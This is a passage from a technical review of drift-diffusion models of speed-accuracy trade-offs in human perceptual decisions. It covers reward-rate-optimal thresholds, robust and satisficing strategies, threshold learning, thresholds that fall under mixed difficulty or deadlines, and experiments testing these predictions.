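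The weight can also be negative. *A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making* uses a "subjective" reward rate because some people and animals favour speed over accuracy, and others the reverse. A general theory of personal preference therefore allows deviations in both directions, so explaining why most people are too slow requires a further reason, such as those Maddox and Bohil gave.

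People could also set a higher threshold because they value a reward on the current trial more than the same reward on a later one, a possibility that Bogacz and colleagues mention in their later paper. Someone with this preference cares less about the future trials that a slow decision postpones, so they have less reason to hurry the current one.

### Overshooting costs less than undershooting

A decision-maker who cares only about reward rate also has a reason to err towards a high threshold, because reward rate falls more steeply below the best threshold than above it. The table shows this for the clear dots (ã = 9.1 per second) with a total delay of half a second.

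| Normalised threshold z̃ | Error rate | Rewards per minute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s too low | 43.5% | 67.6 | 25% |
| 0.05 s too low | 23.7% | 85.8 | 5% |
| Best (0.114 s) | 11.1% | 90.6 | – |
| 0.05 s too high | 4.8% | 88.1 | 3% |
| 0.10 s too high | 2.0% | 83.3 | 8% |

A reward-seeker might still wait longer because the average time per reward changes faster when the threshold is near zero than when it is far above the best value. Near zero, errors are common and each one brings a delay without a reward, so raising the threshold by a hundredth of a second saves about nine hundredths of a second per reward. Far above the best value, errors are already rare, and the same increase adds about a hundredth of a second per reward.

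Bogacz and colleagues proved that setting the threshold slightly too high reduces the reward rate less than setting it too low by the same amount, at every signal-to-noise ratio and every delay. They concluded that a chooser who is unsure where the best threshold lies should favour a higher one. On this view, the chooser's threshold looks too high only when compared with that of a chooser who can set it exactly.

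How far above the best exact threshold a reward-seeker should aim depends on how unsteady their threshold is. Suppose that in each block the threshold lands 0.05 seconds above or below its target, with equal probability. The target that earns most over many blocks is then about 0.138 seconds, roughly a fifth above the best exact threshold of 0.114. Aiming at 0.138 earns an average of 87.7 rewards a minute, compared with 86.9 for aiming at 0.114. This much unsteadiness justifies a modest overshoot, but it would take much less steady control, or some other motive, to explain a threshold twice the best value.

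The asymmetry is also weaker when the chooser's threshold is proportionally closer to the optimum. For the faint dots (ã = 1 per second) with a 2-second delay, setting the threshold 25% too high reduces earnings by about 1.0%, while setting it 25% too low reduces them by about 1.3%.

### Misjudged delays

The best threshold depends on the total delay, which participants usually have to estimate. Timing experiments have found that people's typical error in estimating a duration is proportional to its length. Someone who is typically wrong by a tenth of a second about a one-second pause will be wrong by about two tenths about a two-second pause.

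Such mistakes alone do not explain a general tendency to be slow, because people who overestimate the pause set the threshold too high, while those who underestimate it set it too low. Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes (2010), in *Robust versus optimal strategies for two-alternative forced choice tasks*, therefore considered people who know their estimates are unreliable and try to guard against the errors.

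One form of protection is the maximin strategy of choosing the threshold whose lowest possible reward rate is highest. Suppose the chooser believes the true delay is within a fraction α of the estimate. For any threshold, the reward rate is lowest at the longest delay in that range, so the maximin chooser uses the threshold that would be best for a delay of (1 + α) times the estimate. If the estimates are right on average, this stretches the optimal performance curve upwards by a factor of 1 + α and leaves its peak at an error rate of 17.4%.

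With the clear dots, a chooser who estimates a delay of 0.5 seconds and allows for a 40% error in that estimate acts as if the delay were 0.7 seconds. The threshold rises from 0.114 to 0.133 seconds, and the error rate falls from 11% to 8%. The higher threshold lowers earnings by about half a percent if the delay is 0.5 seconds, and raises them by about half a percent if it is 0.7.

Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In Zacksenhouse and colleagues' version, robust-satisficing, the chooser first decides on an acceptable reward rate R, below the maximum, and then picks the threshold that guarantees at least R over the widest possible range of delays. A higher threshold helps because it reduces errors. Fewer errors mean fewer pauses for each reward, so an unexpectedly long pause lowers the reward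 rate less.

Without an error timeout, the robust-satisficing threshold satisfies

sinh(2ãz̃) + 2ãz̃ = ã/R

This is the condition for minimising Bayes risk, with q replaced by 1/R, the longest acceptable time per reward. The two curves therefore have the same shape and peak at an error rate of 13.5%. A person who will settle for a lower reward rate should set a higher threshold, even if they place no extra value on accuracy.

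The extra protection can be so small that a chooser has little practical reason to seek it. With the clear dots and a half-second delay, someone content with 60 rewards a minute would use a threshold of 0.141 seconds and make errors on 7% of trials. They could still earn 60 a minute if the delay were 62% longer than expected, compared with 60% longer under the ordinary best threshold.

Both strategies also depend on the chooser's attitude to uncertainty. Uncertainty about the delay raises the threshold only if the chooser guards against bad cases instead of maximising average earnings. Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds in half of all blocks and 0.7 seconds in the rest, and the chooser cannot tell which kind of block is running. A chooser who wants to earn the most over many blocks should lower the threshold to about 0.10 seconds, because blocks with short delays offer more rewards and should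 count for more.

*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* instead links poor timing to the lopsided curve, and cites evidence that people can monitor how uncertain their own timing is. That argument works if poor timing makes the threshold unsteady, as in the example where it misses its target by 0.05 seconds.

Zacksenhouse and colleagues also applied the maximin strategy to uncertainty about how clear the stimulus is. Uncertainty about the noise raises the curve but moves its peak to a lower error rate. Uncertainty about the drift rate lowers the curve below the ordinary one at most error rates, which would make people too fast. Of the strategies they compared, maximin with uncertain delays best fitted the data from 80 people. For the lowest-earning tenth of participants, however, the fit required α = 5.84. These people would have had to plan for a pause almost seven times as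 long as their estimate, which is hard to explain by ordinary timing errors.

### Learning the threshold

Participants also have to find the best threshold by trying different values, and may stay above it for a long time. Myung and Busemeyer (1989) compared two learning rules for this process, using a task in which people saw the results of successive medical tests until they chose a diagnosis. The instructions were to minimise Bayes risk, and the number of tests took the place of decision time.

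Under error correction, the chooser raises the threshold after a wrong answer and lowers it after a right one. In a simple version with constant step sizes, the threshold settles where the upward and downward steps balance. If upward steps are eight times as large as downward ones, they balance when one trial in nine is wrong, an error rate of 11%. That error rate maximises reward rate for the clear dots with a half-second delay. With a 2-second delay, the best error rate is 2.9%, but the rule would still settle at 11%. Error correction can therefore keep accuracy steady, but it reaches the highest reward rate only if the step sizes happen to suit the delay.

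In hill climbing, the chooser moves the threshold in the same direction as the last adjustment after a reward and reverses direction after an error. Myung and Busemeyer found signs of both rules in their data, and their later work favoured hill climbing. Participants took a hundred trials or more to come close to the best threshold.

Under a rule Erev proposed in 1998, the chooser keeps a running estimate of the reward from each of several possible settings and picks those with higher estimates more often. The chooser doesn't need to know whether to raise or lower the current setting. Erev designed the rule for cut-offs in tasks with a set viewing time, but Bogacz and colleagues note that the same approach would work for thresholds. Because the reward-rate curve is lopsided, a threshold somewhat above the best one earns more than one equally far below. The chooser will therefore pick the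 higher one more often, and the average choice will be above the best value.

They give a similar argument for hill climbing. Below the best threshold the curve is steep, so the chooser can easily tell that a higher threshold earns more. Above it the slope is gentle, so the benefit of lowering the threshold is harder to notice. The same reasoning predicts better performance on easier tasks, where the curve is steeper on both sides. With a 1-second delay, setting the threshold 0.05 seconds too low loses about 5% of earnings if ã is 14.1 per second but only 1% if ã is 4.

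*Learning to maximize reward rate* describes a computer model that learns from the opportunity cost of time. On each trial the model draws a threshold at random from a bell-shaped distribution and then calculates

δ = r − ρ·d

where r is the reward on that trial, d is how long the trial lasted, and ρ is the model's current estimate of the reward rate. The product ρ·d is what the same time would usually have earned. If δ is positive, the centre of the distribution moves towards the threshold just used, and if δ is negative it moves away. The full model treats the experiment as a semi-Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for choices whose consequences take varying amounts of time. It can learn separate thresholds for several kinds of trial, provided that a cue announces which kind comes next.

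In simulations with one kind of trial, the model started with a high threshold, which made it slow and accurate. The threshold gradually fell, reaching the best value after about 5,800 trials. With two kinds of trial, the reward rate levelled off after about 8,000 trials.

Learning takes so long because a single trial reveals very little about the threshold. With the clear dots and a half-second delay, ρ is about 1.5 rewards per second under the best threshold. On a 0.6-second trial, a correct answer gives a δ of about +0.1 and an error gives −0.9. If the threshold is 0.05 seconds too high, the average δ is only about −0.03. The learner has to detect this small average even though δ varies much more from trial to trial, mostly by luck.

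The same noise affects someone who starts with too low a threshold. The curve is about 2.6 times as steep 0.05 seconds below the best threshold as it is 0.05 seconds above. But errors are more common below it, which makes the scatter in earnings about twice as large and cancels much of the advantage of the steeper slope. In another simulation, the model in *Learning to maximize reward rate* started below the best threshold and learned just as well. Slow learning can therefore explain why a person who starts with a high threshold keeps it for thousands of trials, but not why they started with one.

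A faster rule by Simen and colleagues offers one possible reason. It sets the threshold at a maximum value minus a constant times the current estimate of reward rate. A newcomer who has earned nothing yet has an estimate of zero, so the threshold starts at the maximum and drops quickly as rewards arrive. The rule reaches the best threshold only if the maximum and the constant already suit the task. Simen and colleagues assume people have learned suitable values through earlier practice.

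Even when the display seems hopeless, a learner also has a reason not to guess. As Bogacz and colleagues point out, someone whose threshold stays near zero gathers almost no evidence and would not notice if the display became easier. Occasionally looking longer slightly reduces reward but lets the learner detect such a change.

### Telling the explanations apart

The peaks of the performance curves distinguish some of these explanations. The table uses q = 0.5 for RA and RRm, α = 0.5 for maximin, and no error timeout.

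| What the chooser does | Error rate at the slowest decisions | Longest decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward rate | 17.4% | 19% of Dtotal |
| Minimises Bayes risk | 13.5% | 0.136q seconds, whatever the delay |
| Maximises RA | 17.4% | 37% of Dtotal |
| Maximises RRm | 21.5% | 38% of Dtotal |
| Uses maximin for uncertain delays | 17.4% | 29% of Dtotal |
| Uses robust-satisficing for uncertain delays | 13.5% | 13.6% of the longest acceptable time per reward |

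RA and maximin are hard to separate in this way, because their curves peak at the same error rate and a free weight can make the peaks equally high. Zacksenhouse and colleagues suggest measuring each participant's sense of time in a separate task. If people wait longer to protect themselves against misjudged delays, those with the poorest timing should be the slowest. Under a strict response deadline, the same people should instead answer early, and less accurately, to avoid missing it. Someone who simply values accuracy has no reason to show either pattern.

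Researchers could also vary the pauses at random without changing their average length. This should make people who guard against long pauses more cautious, but it should not change how much a person likes being accurate. Zacksenhouse and colleagues also propose paying people a fixed sum for reaching a preset score, to see whether they then switch to robust-satisficing.

Practice can test the learning explanation. If people are slow because they have not yet found the threshold that maximises reward rate, their threshold should fall towards it over many sessions, whereas a lasting preference for accuracy should keep their threshold high.

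*Optimal or not; depends on the task* points out that most experiments on this question have used very fast designs, in which ordinary caution looks excessive. *Of monkeys and men* raises a measurement problem. Estimates of how far people are from the best threshold come from models that keep the threshold constant, and these estimates might change if people's thresholds shift during a decision.

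## When difficulty varies or time runs out

A constant threshold maximises reward rate only if every trial is equally hard and participants can look for as long as they like. Many experiments mix easy and hard displays in random order without telling participants which kind they are seeing, and some impose a deadline. In either case, the best threshold can change during a trial.

### A long wait suggests a hard trial

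In *Time-varying decision boundaries* (2017), Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues analysed sessions built from "up" and "down" observations like those in the first section. On half the trials in one session, 70% of the observations point to the correct answer. On the other half, ups and downs are equally common, so any answer is a guess.

If every trial were informative, "up" would have a 97% probability of being right after four more ups than downs, however long that lead took to build. In the mixed session, the longer the same lead took to build, the less likely "up" is to be right.

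| Observations so far | Chance that the trial is uninformative | Chance that "up" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 81% |
| 20 | 67% | 65% |
| 40 | 92% | 54% |

An informative trial often produces four ups in a row. A run of 22 ups and 18 downs has the same lead of four, but it looks much more like coin tosses. Each pair of one up and one down leaves the lead unchanged and multiplies the odds that the trial is informative by 0.84 (0.7 × 0.3 divided by 0.5 × 0.5).

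The chooser should stop because the next observations will probably be as useless as the previous ones, and each one delays a new trial that has an even chance of being informative. Low confidence alone would be a reason to keep looking.

The same thing happens with moving dots. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, worked out how confident a chooser should be when the drift varies from trial to trial. Suppose the drift follows a bell-shaped distribution around zero, with positive values for rightward motion and negative ones for leftward. If the noise c is 1 and the standard deviation of the drift is σ, the probability that the dots are going right is

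g = Φ( x / √(t + 1/σ²) )

Here x is the evidence for right minus the evidence for left, t is the time spent looking, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. With σ = 1, an x of 1 means that "right" has a 79% chance of being correct after half a second, but only 63% after eight seconds. If all trials were equally hard, g would depend on x alone.

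### The Bellman equation

Researchers find the best stopping rule with dynamic programming, which solves a chain of decisions by working backwards from the last one. At each moment the chooser can answer "right", answer "left" or keep looking. The choice depends only on the accumulated evidence x and the elapsed time t, because once these are known, the path the evidence took to reach x provides no further information.

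Let V(x, t) be the value of being in that position under the best policy. With one unit for a correct answer and nothing for an error, V is the largest of three quantities:

- answer "right": g − ρ·(D + T0 + (1 − g)·Dp)
- answer "left": (1 − g) − ρ·(D + T0 + g·Dp)
- keep looking: E[V(x + δx, t + δt)] − ρ·δt

This is the Bellman equation for the task, adapted from the one Drugowitsch and colleagues derived. The first two lines give the chance of a reward minus the opportunity cost of the time before the next trial, including any error timeout. In the third line, E[V] is the average value of the chooser's position after another short interval δt, and ρ·δt is the opportunity cost of that interval, where ρ is the opportunity cost per unit time. The threshold at time t is the level of evidence at which answering becomes as good as continuing to gather evidence.

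A computer solves the equation backwards. It starts from a time so late that the chooser would certainly have answered, where V is the value of the better answer, and then steps towards the start of the trial. Drugowitsch and colleagues used steps of 5 milliseconds. If all decisions ended within 2 seconds, they started at 10 seconds.

The calculation needs a value for ρ, but ρ is the reward rate under the best policy, which is unknown until the equation is solved. The solution is to guess ρ and check the guess against the value of V at the start of a trial. This should be exactly zero, because V is the reward minus what would usually be earned in the same time. If the guess is too low, too little is subtracted for time and the starting value is positive; if it is too high, the starting value is negative.

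The task with clear dots and a half-second delay is a simple check because its difficulty never changes. Guessing a reward rate of 1 per second gives a starting value of about +0.31, and guessing 2 gives −0.28. The value reaches zero at 1.51 rewards per second, or about 90.6 a minute, which matches the maximum found earlier for this task. The best threshold is also constant, as expected when difficulty is fixed.

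Setting ρ to zero turns this into the problem of maximising expected reward per trial. All the delays drop out, and the equation becomes

V(x, t) = max{ g, 1 − g, E[V(x + δx, t + δt)] }

The starting value is now the expected reward from one trial and no longer has to be zero. Another observation carries no penalty and may still change the answer, so, as in the first section, the chooser never has a reason to stop. In the mixed session, this chooser would keep going after 40 unhelpful observations, because the trial still has an 8% chance of being informative.

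Drugowitsch and colleagues also include a separate penalty for gathering evidence, which could represent the effort of paying attention. This penalty can make it worth stopping even when ρ is zero. If it rises during a trial, the best threshold can fall even when all trials are equally hard.

### When the best threshold falls, stays flat or rises

Drugowitsch and colleagues found that the threshold should fall during the trial when difficulty varies widely and each observation carries a penalty. The chooser should follow the same falling threshold on every trial, since they cannot tell at the start how hard the trial is. Malhotra and colleagues then removed the penalty and any deadline to test whether mixed difficulty alone was enough to make a falling threshold optimal. The table gives their results for a delay of 150 observation intervals between trials, with easy and hard trials equally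 common in the mixed sessions.

| Observations pointing the right way, easy trials | Same, hard trials | Lead needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | (no hard trials) | 5 throughout |
| 70% | 50% | 4 at first, falling to 0 by observation 44 |
| 70% | 52% | Falls |
| 70% | 55% | Falls slightly |
| 70% | 60% | 5 throughout the first 50 observations |
| 95% | 60% | 4 at first, rising to 6 |

Mixed difficulty is therefore enough to make the threshold fall, but it falls steeply only when some trials give little or no information. Malhotra and colleagues proved that if any share of the trials is uninformative, the threshold must eventually reach zero. When the hard trials are harder but still informative, the best threshold may hardly change.

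The last row follows from the earlier result that the best threshold is highest at intermediate difficulty. At the start of a mixed trial, the best threshold lies at or between the best thresholds for easy trials alone and hard trials alone. As time passes without an answer, the trial is increasingly likely to be hard, so the threshold moves towards the one for hard trials. That threshold is zero if the hard trials are hopeless. But if the easy trials are so easy that a small lead is enough, the hard trials need a larger lead, and the threshold rises.

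Even then, the confidence needed to answer falls as the trial goes on. In the last row, if a trial starts with four ups, "up" has a 97% probability of being correct. A lead of six after 20 observations almost certainly comes from a hard trial, and the probability is only 92%. A chooser who maximises reward rate can therefore demand more evidence over time while accepting a greater risk of error.

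With more than two levels of difficulty, the best threshold can rise, level off and then fall. For the 70% trials alone, cutting the delay from 150 to 50 intervals lowers the best lead from five to three. In the mixed sessions, as in the simpler ones, only the delay after an error affects the threshold.

Elapsed time should also change how the chooser uses prior knowledge. When one answer is more common and difficulty is constant, the best policy gives that answer a fixed head start. In a mixed session, the head start should grow over time, since a long wait suggests that the observations are unreliable and the prior odds are the better guide. In one of Malhotra and colleagues' examples, "up" is correct on 70% of trials, and the best policy eventually is to answer "up" even when the observations slightly favour "down".

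They also considered a chooser who can skip a trial. If all trials are equally hard, skipping is pointless because the next trial will need just as much work. In the session with uninformative trials, skipping is worthwhile after a long and inconclusive wait if the next trial comes 20 intervals after a skip instead of 150. If the delay after a skip is 40 intervals, the best policy never skips, because guessing becomes worthwhile first.

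### How little a flat threshold loses

A falling threshold is better than a flat one in the session with uninformative trials, but the possible gain is small. With a delay of 150 intervals, the best flat threshold is a lead of three, which yields about 4.52 rewards per 1,000 intervals. A chooser who was told at the start of each trial whether it was informative would guess at once on the uninformative trials, wait for a lead of five on the others, and earn 4.76. Nobody without that information can do better, so a falling threshold can yield at most about 5% more than the best flat one.

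Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019), in *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*, measured how much reward a flat threshold loses across 201 combinations of evidence rates. In their task two lights flash at different rates, and the chooser has up to 30 observations to decide which flashes more often. Each observation carries a points penalty. The best flat threshold earned at least 95% of the maximum reward in 85% of the combinations when the penalty rose during the trial, and in 95% when it fell. It lost most in difficult tasks with rising penalties. In nearly impossible tasks the loss disappeared, because the best policy with either kind of threshold is to guess immediately. The simulations kept trial length fixed and did not mix difficulties, so they measure only the loss that arises when the penalty changes during a trial.

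The most useful evidence on mixed difficulty comes from Malhotra and colleagues, who reconstructed nine published experiments that used moving dots, brightness, colour, distance and number. They estimated the mixture of difficulties in each experiment and calculated the threshold that maximises reward rate. In most cases this threshold stayed nearly constant during a trial, but it fell a little where many trials were very hard. The reconstruction is approximate because researchers cannot directly observe how much evidence a participant draws from a stimulus, but the thresholds' slopes changed little over a wide range of delays.

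This makes flat thresholds in such experiments hard to interpret. A participant who maximised reward rate perfectly would produce response times very close to those from a constant threshold, so the absence of a clear fall in the threshold is weak evidence about their goal. To test the theory, an experimenter needs a mixture of difficulties for which it predicts a large change in threshold, such as one with many uninformative trials.

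### Deadlines

A deadline lowers the best threshold even when every trial is equally hard. Suppose the chooser can see only three more observations and ups lead by three. Three downs in a row would only tie the counts, so "down" cannot become the better answer. If time has any value, the chooser should answer now. The same argument applies with any number of observations left, so the best threshold cannot exceed that number and must reach zero at the deadline.

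In some early experiments on this problem, participants bought pieces of information one at a time. *Of monkeys and men* describes a 1971 result by Rapoport and Burkheimer that when a buyer knows the maximum number of pieces and each piece costs more than the one before, the policy with the smallest expected loss uses a threshold that falls with every purchase.

When the chooser doesn't know exactly when the deadline will come, the Bellman equation needs one more term. Let h be the chance per second that the deadline arrives now, if it has not arrived already, and let L be what the chooser would lose by missing it. A short interval of looking then costs

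(ρ + h·L)·δt

If h rises during the trial, each extra moment of looking loses more, so the threshold should fall. Frazier and Yu solved a problem of this kind in 2007, with a fixed penalty for missing a random deadline. According to Malhotra and colleagues' summary of that work, the best threshold falls more steeply when the average deadline is earlier and when deadlines vary more.

Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, used hidden deadlines to raise the cost of time in a task with moving dots. They drew the deadlines from a distribution for which h is zero up to a minimum time and then rises linearly, and set its parameters so that a participant who kept to their old policy would lose about 10% of trials. The theory predicts that thresholds fall more steeply under these conditions, and the thresholds they estimated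 for their four participants changed in that direction.

A rule that delays early rewards has the opposite effect. In the monkey experiments that Drugowitsch and colleagues analysed, a reward never arrived before a minimum time, such as 0.8 seconds after the dots appeared. An animal that answered sooner had to wait, so looking at the dots until the minimum time did not delay the reward. Unless looking takes effort, the best policy is to keep looking until that time has passed and only then apply an ordinary threshold.

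A participant also gives up less by looking longer near the end of a timed block. Once there is no time left for another trial, they should spend nearly all the remaining seconds on the last display.

### Changes within a trial

Sometimes the chooser knows that conditions will change during a decision, as when a bird foraging at dawn can expect the light to improve. In *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022) solved the Bellman equation for tasks in which either the reward for a correct answer or the quality of the evidence changes at a known time.

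If the reward for a correct answer jumps from 1 unit to 10 after half a second, the chooser should wait for the jump, however strong the evidence. In this set-up, there is one second between trials, and looking subtracts 1 unit per second on top of the opportunity cost. The reward rate cannot exceed about 6.3 units per second, so waiting for the jump loses at most about 3.7 units. Even someone with no evidence gains 4.5 units by waiting, because a guess is right half the time. If a high reward is instead about to drop sharply, the best threshold falls to zero just before the drop, so that the chooser always answers in time.

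For smaller changes, the best threshold can rise and fall within a single trial, even though the reward changes only once. Barendregt and colleagues compared the best policy with the best constant threshold and found that the constant one did worst when the reward went from low to high, because many answers came too early. When the reward dropped, both policies earned about the same. These strong effects depend on the chooser knowing how the reward will change. When the chooser had to infer the current reward from noisy cues, the best threshold followed the expected reward.

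When the quality of the evidence changes, the best threshold moves in a simpler way. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, displayed the evidence as the position of a pigeon wandering between two piles of seeds. If the pigeon's movements become more informative partway through, the threshold should on average rise at the change, because each further step now adds more accuracy.

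If the movements become less informative, the best response depends on the chooser's current threshold. A chooser with a high threshold should lower it to avoid spending a long time on poor evidence. One with a very low threshold has been answering almost at random and should raise it, since a few more steps improve accuracy and take little time. Participants' thresholds moved roughly in the directions that would raise their reward rate.

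To calculate reward rates for changes like these, researchers need error rates and decision times for a process whose drift varies. Srivastava, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models*, derived formulas for both when drift, noise and thresholds change in any number of stages.

### A finite run of related trials

In the tasks described so far, the correct answer on one trial did not help predict the correct answer on the next. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* examines a run of known length in which the correct answer tends to repeat from one trial to the next, and the chooser gets no feedback until the end. The goal is still to maximise reward per unit of time over the whole run.

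When the correct answer tends to repeat, what the chooser learns on one trial helps with the next. Suppose it repeats 90% of the time and the chooser is 90% sure of the last one. Before the next stimulus appears, the same answer has an 82% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The evidence should therefore start closer to the threshold for that answer, which shortens the decision.

Early decisions deserve more time because their evidence is useful again in later trials, so the best thresholds fall from the first trial to the last. If repeats are only slightly more common than changes, the threshold stays almost constant until the final trial and then drops. If repeats are very common, the chooser should make the last few decisions instantly by repeating the previous answer.

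In a run of two trials with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 per second, a 2-second delay and a 90% chance that the correct answer repeats, the best policy takes about 0.7 seconds over the first decision and is right 78% of the time. It then gives the same answer again without looking, which is right 72% of the time. This yields about 19.2 rewards a minute. The best constant threshold gives 74% accuracy on both trials and about 18.9 rewards a minute, so changing the threshold between trials adds little more than 1%.

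The finite length of the run doesn't produce this pattern by itself. If the trials are unrelated, the best threshold is the same on all of them. Feedback after every trial would also remove the reason for extra care at the start, because the chooser would learn the correct answer however briefly they had looked. If the correct answer never changes and there is no feedback, it is worth looking for a very long time before the first decision in a long run, because the chooser can repeat that answer on every later trial without taking more time to decide.

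## Human experiments that vary delay and difficulty

Three studies published between 2009 and 2011 tested the constant-threshold theory by changing the wait between trials or the clarity of the display and checking whether people's thresholds moved as predicted. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen, who developed the theory with Bogacz and colleagues, co-authored all three, so none is a fully independent test. People mostly moved their thresholds in the predicted direction but set them too high, although in one study long practice removed most of the excess for clear displays.

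### Longer waits and unequal odds

Simen, Contreras and colleagues (2009), in *Reward rate optimization in two-alternative decision making*, collected a large amount of data from nine people, who judged the direction of moving dots. The wait before the next trial was the same after right and wrong answers, and conditions stayed constant within each block. Between blocks, the experimenters changed the wait, or made one direction more common or more rewarding than the other.

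Bogacz and colleagues report that the nine people's thresholds rose with the wait and correlated strongly with the best thresholds, but were too high on average. Holmes and Cohen (2014) report in *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents* that participants still earned 97–99% of the maximum reward on average. The two findings are compatible because, as the earlier examples showed, a threshold somewhat above the best one lowers the reward rate only slightly. High earnings are therefore weak evidence that someone has found the best threshold.

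When one direction is more common, the best head start for it depends on the delay. Suppose the dots are clear and go left on 90% of trials. If the total delay is 2 seconds, the evidence should start 63% of the way to the left threshold, and the chooser should still look. If the total delay is half a second, the best policy is to answer "left" as soon as the dots appear, because the prior odds of 9 to 1 are already good enough. This earns 108 rewards a minute, and any time spent looking would lower the rate.

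Simen's participants sometimes answered this way. When the odds were unequal, their response times formed two clusters, as Balci and colleagues describe. The faster cluster matched the time people need just to notice that dots have appeared, and it shrank as the odds approached fifty-fifty, which is the direction the theory predicts. But under the theory, a single policy is best for a whole block, so if people mixed guesses with careful answers in the same block, they weren't following it exactly. A starting point that varied from trial to trial, and sometimes fell on the threshold, could also produce such a mixture.

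Most of Simen's evidence for near-optimal behaviour came from conditions in which people were right more than 85% of the time, so it supports few conclusions about displays so hard that guessing is nearly the best policy.

### Four patterns of delay

Bogacz and colleagues tested many more people, 80 in all, for one session each. In their first experiment, 20 people judged moving dots, of which 11% moved together. In the second, 60 people judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a 10-by-10 grid. Easy blocks had 40 or 60 asterisks, and hard blocks had 47 or 53.

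Participants were told to gain as many points as possible. Each correct answer earned one cent, and the highest earner in each group of 20 won a further $100. A person who got 30 answers right per minute would have made $10.50 in the 35 minutes of the first experiment, and a 1-in-20 chance at the prize was worth another $5 on average. Blocks lasted seven minutes in the first experiment and four in the second, however many trials a person completed.

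Three of the four delay patterns had a fixed wait after every response, of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. The fourth had a wait of 0.5 seconds, with a timeout of 1.5 seconds after an error. Participants knew that the delays differed between blocks but had to learn their lengths from experience.

Some early participants in the asterisk task avoided the trade-off by holding one key down for a whole block. Their response time was zero and they were right half the time, so with a half-second wait they earned 60 rewards a minute. Someone who looked at a hard display (ã = 1 per second) and needed 0.35 seconds for perception and movement could earn at most about 41. The experimenters ruled out this strategy by requiring later participants to release both keys before each trial.

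The simplest of the theory's four predictions for these experiments is that people should be slower and more accurate when the wait is longer. This held in the data from all participants. After the researchers subtracted each person's average, longer waits were associated with lower error rates (a correlation of −0.53 in the first experiment and −0.32 in the second) and longer response times (0.29 and 0.31). Among people who earned more than the median, the difference in response time between the longest and shortest waits appeared within about 20 trials of the start of a block. Data from the lower earners were too noisy to show how quickly they adjusted.

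Twenty trials is far fewer than the hundred or more that Myung and Busemeyer's participants needed to find a good threshold. Bogacz and colleagues suggest that people may be better adapted to maximising reward rate than to minimising a weighted sum of time and errors. Their estimate is also much more precise, because they averaged over about 700 blocks, while the older study had at most six learning episodes per condition.

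A less obvious prediction is that people should behave the same with a 2-second wait as with a half-second wait plus a 1.5-second timeout, because both total 2 seconds. This prediction failed for participants as a whole. Error rates and response times both differed between the two conditions in the dots experiment, and response times differed in the asterisk experiment.

In the asterisk experiment, however, people who earned more than the median behaved almost identically in the two conditions. Their error rates and response times did differ significantly between every other pair of delay conditions, so the test was sensitive enough to detect the other effects of delay. This makes it less likely that a real difference between these two conditions went undetected.

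The third prediction is that a person's fitted threshold equals the best threshold. Bogacz and colleagues published the fitted values for one participant in the dots experiment, who had a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.8 per second. The best thresholds in this table follow from those values and the condition derived earlier.

| Delay | Participant's normalised threshold | Best normalised threshold | Participant's error rate in the model | Best error rate |
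|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.18 s | 0.21 s | 14.9% | 12.3% |
| 1 s | 0.24 s | 0.25 s | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 s | 0.28 s | 0.31 s | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 s, plus 1.5 s after errors | 0.31 s | 0.31 s | 4.8% | 4.7% |

This person's threshold rose by 53% between the shortest and longest waits, almost exactly as much as the theory requires. They were slightly too hasty, but their haste would have cost them less than a third of a percent of their earnings in any condition.

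Most people set their thresholds too high. In the dots experiment, average thresholds were significantly above the best ones for the half-second and one-second waits. In the asterisk experiment, they were significantly too high in seven of the eight combinations of delay and difficulty. The higher-earning half of the asterisk group came much closer to the best thresholds, differing significantly from them only for the hard display with a half-second wait.

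Across participants, actual thresholds correlated with the best ones at 0.44 in the dots experiment, and at 0.67 for easy and 0.25 for hard asterisk displays. This version of the correlation falls if everybody's threshold is too high. But both thresholds in each comparison were normalised by dividing them by the same person's estimated drift rate. Drift rates differ between people, so this shared divisor may produce part of the correlation.

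The fourth prediction is the optimal performance curve. Averaged over all participants, decision times rose and then fell as errors became more common. They were longest at error rates of 15–20%, which matches the predicted peak at 17.4%, but they were longer than the curve predicts. The pattern was much less reliable for individuals, and only 12 of the 60 people in the asterisk experiment had decision times that correlated significantly with the curve. The 30% of all participants who earned most fell on the curve in every range of error rates except the lowest, from 0 to 5%. This exception is expected, because the curve predicts a decision time of zero for a person who makes no errors in a block.

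Agreement was better for easy displays than for hard ones, perhaps partly because some people stopped making the kind of decision that the model describes. One participant wrote of the hard grids, "I will roughly count each row", and took up to 9.1 seconds to answer. Two others reported looking for empty cells instead of asterisks. A drift diffusion model can fit a high threshold to someone who is counting, but that threshold would not describe how they decided.

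### Adding a weight for accuracy

Bogacz and colleagues then tested whether a preference for accuracy could explain the excess caution. They divided the 80 participants by earnings and fitted the two scores from the earlier section, RA and RRm, to blocks without an error timeout. In the table, a likelihood ratio of 43 means the data are 43 times as probable under one score as under the other. The decision times come from the RA curve.

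| | Top 30% | Middle 60% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on accuracy (q) in RA | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.096 |
| Longest decision time under RA, as a share of Dtotal | 24% | 40% | 138% |
| Weight on accuracy (q) in RRm | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood ratio, RA to plain reward rate | 43 | over 10²⁰ | over 10⁵ |
| Likelihood ratio, RA to RRm | 1.2 | 4.8 | 43 |

For the lower 70% of earners, both accuracy-weighted scores fit far better than plain reward rate. RA fits the slowest group better than RRm does, because RRm with a large weight predicts the longest decisions at higher error rates than the data show. But the fitted weight in RA for that group is the largest for which the curve exists, which suggests that something besides a moderate preference for accuracy was slowing these eight people down.

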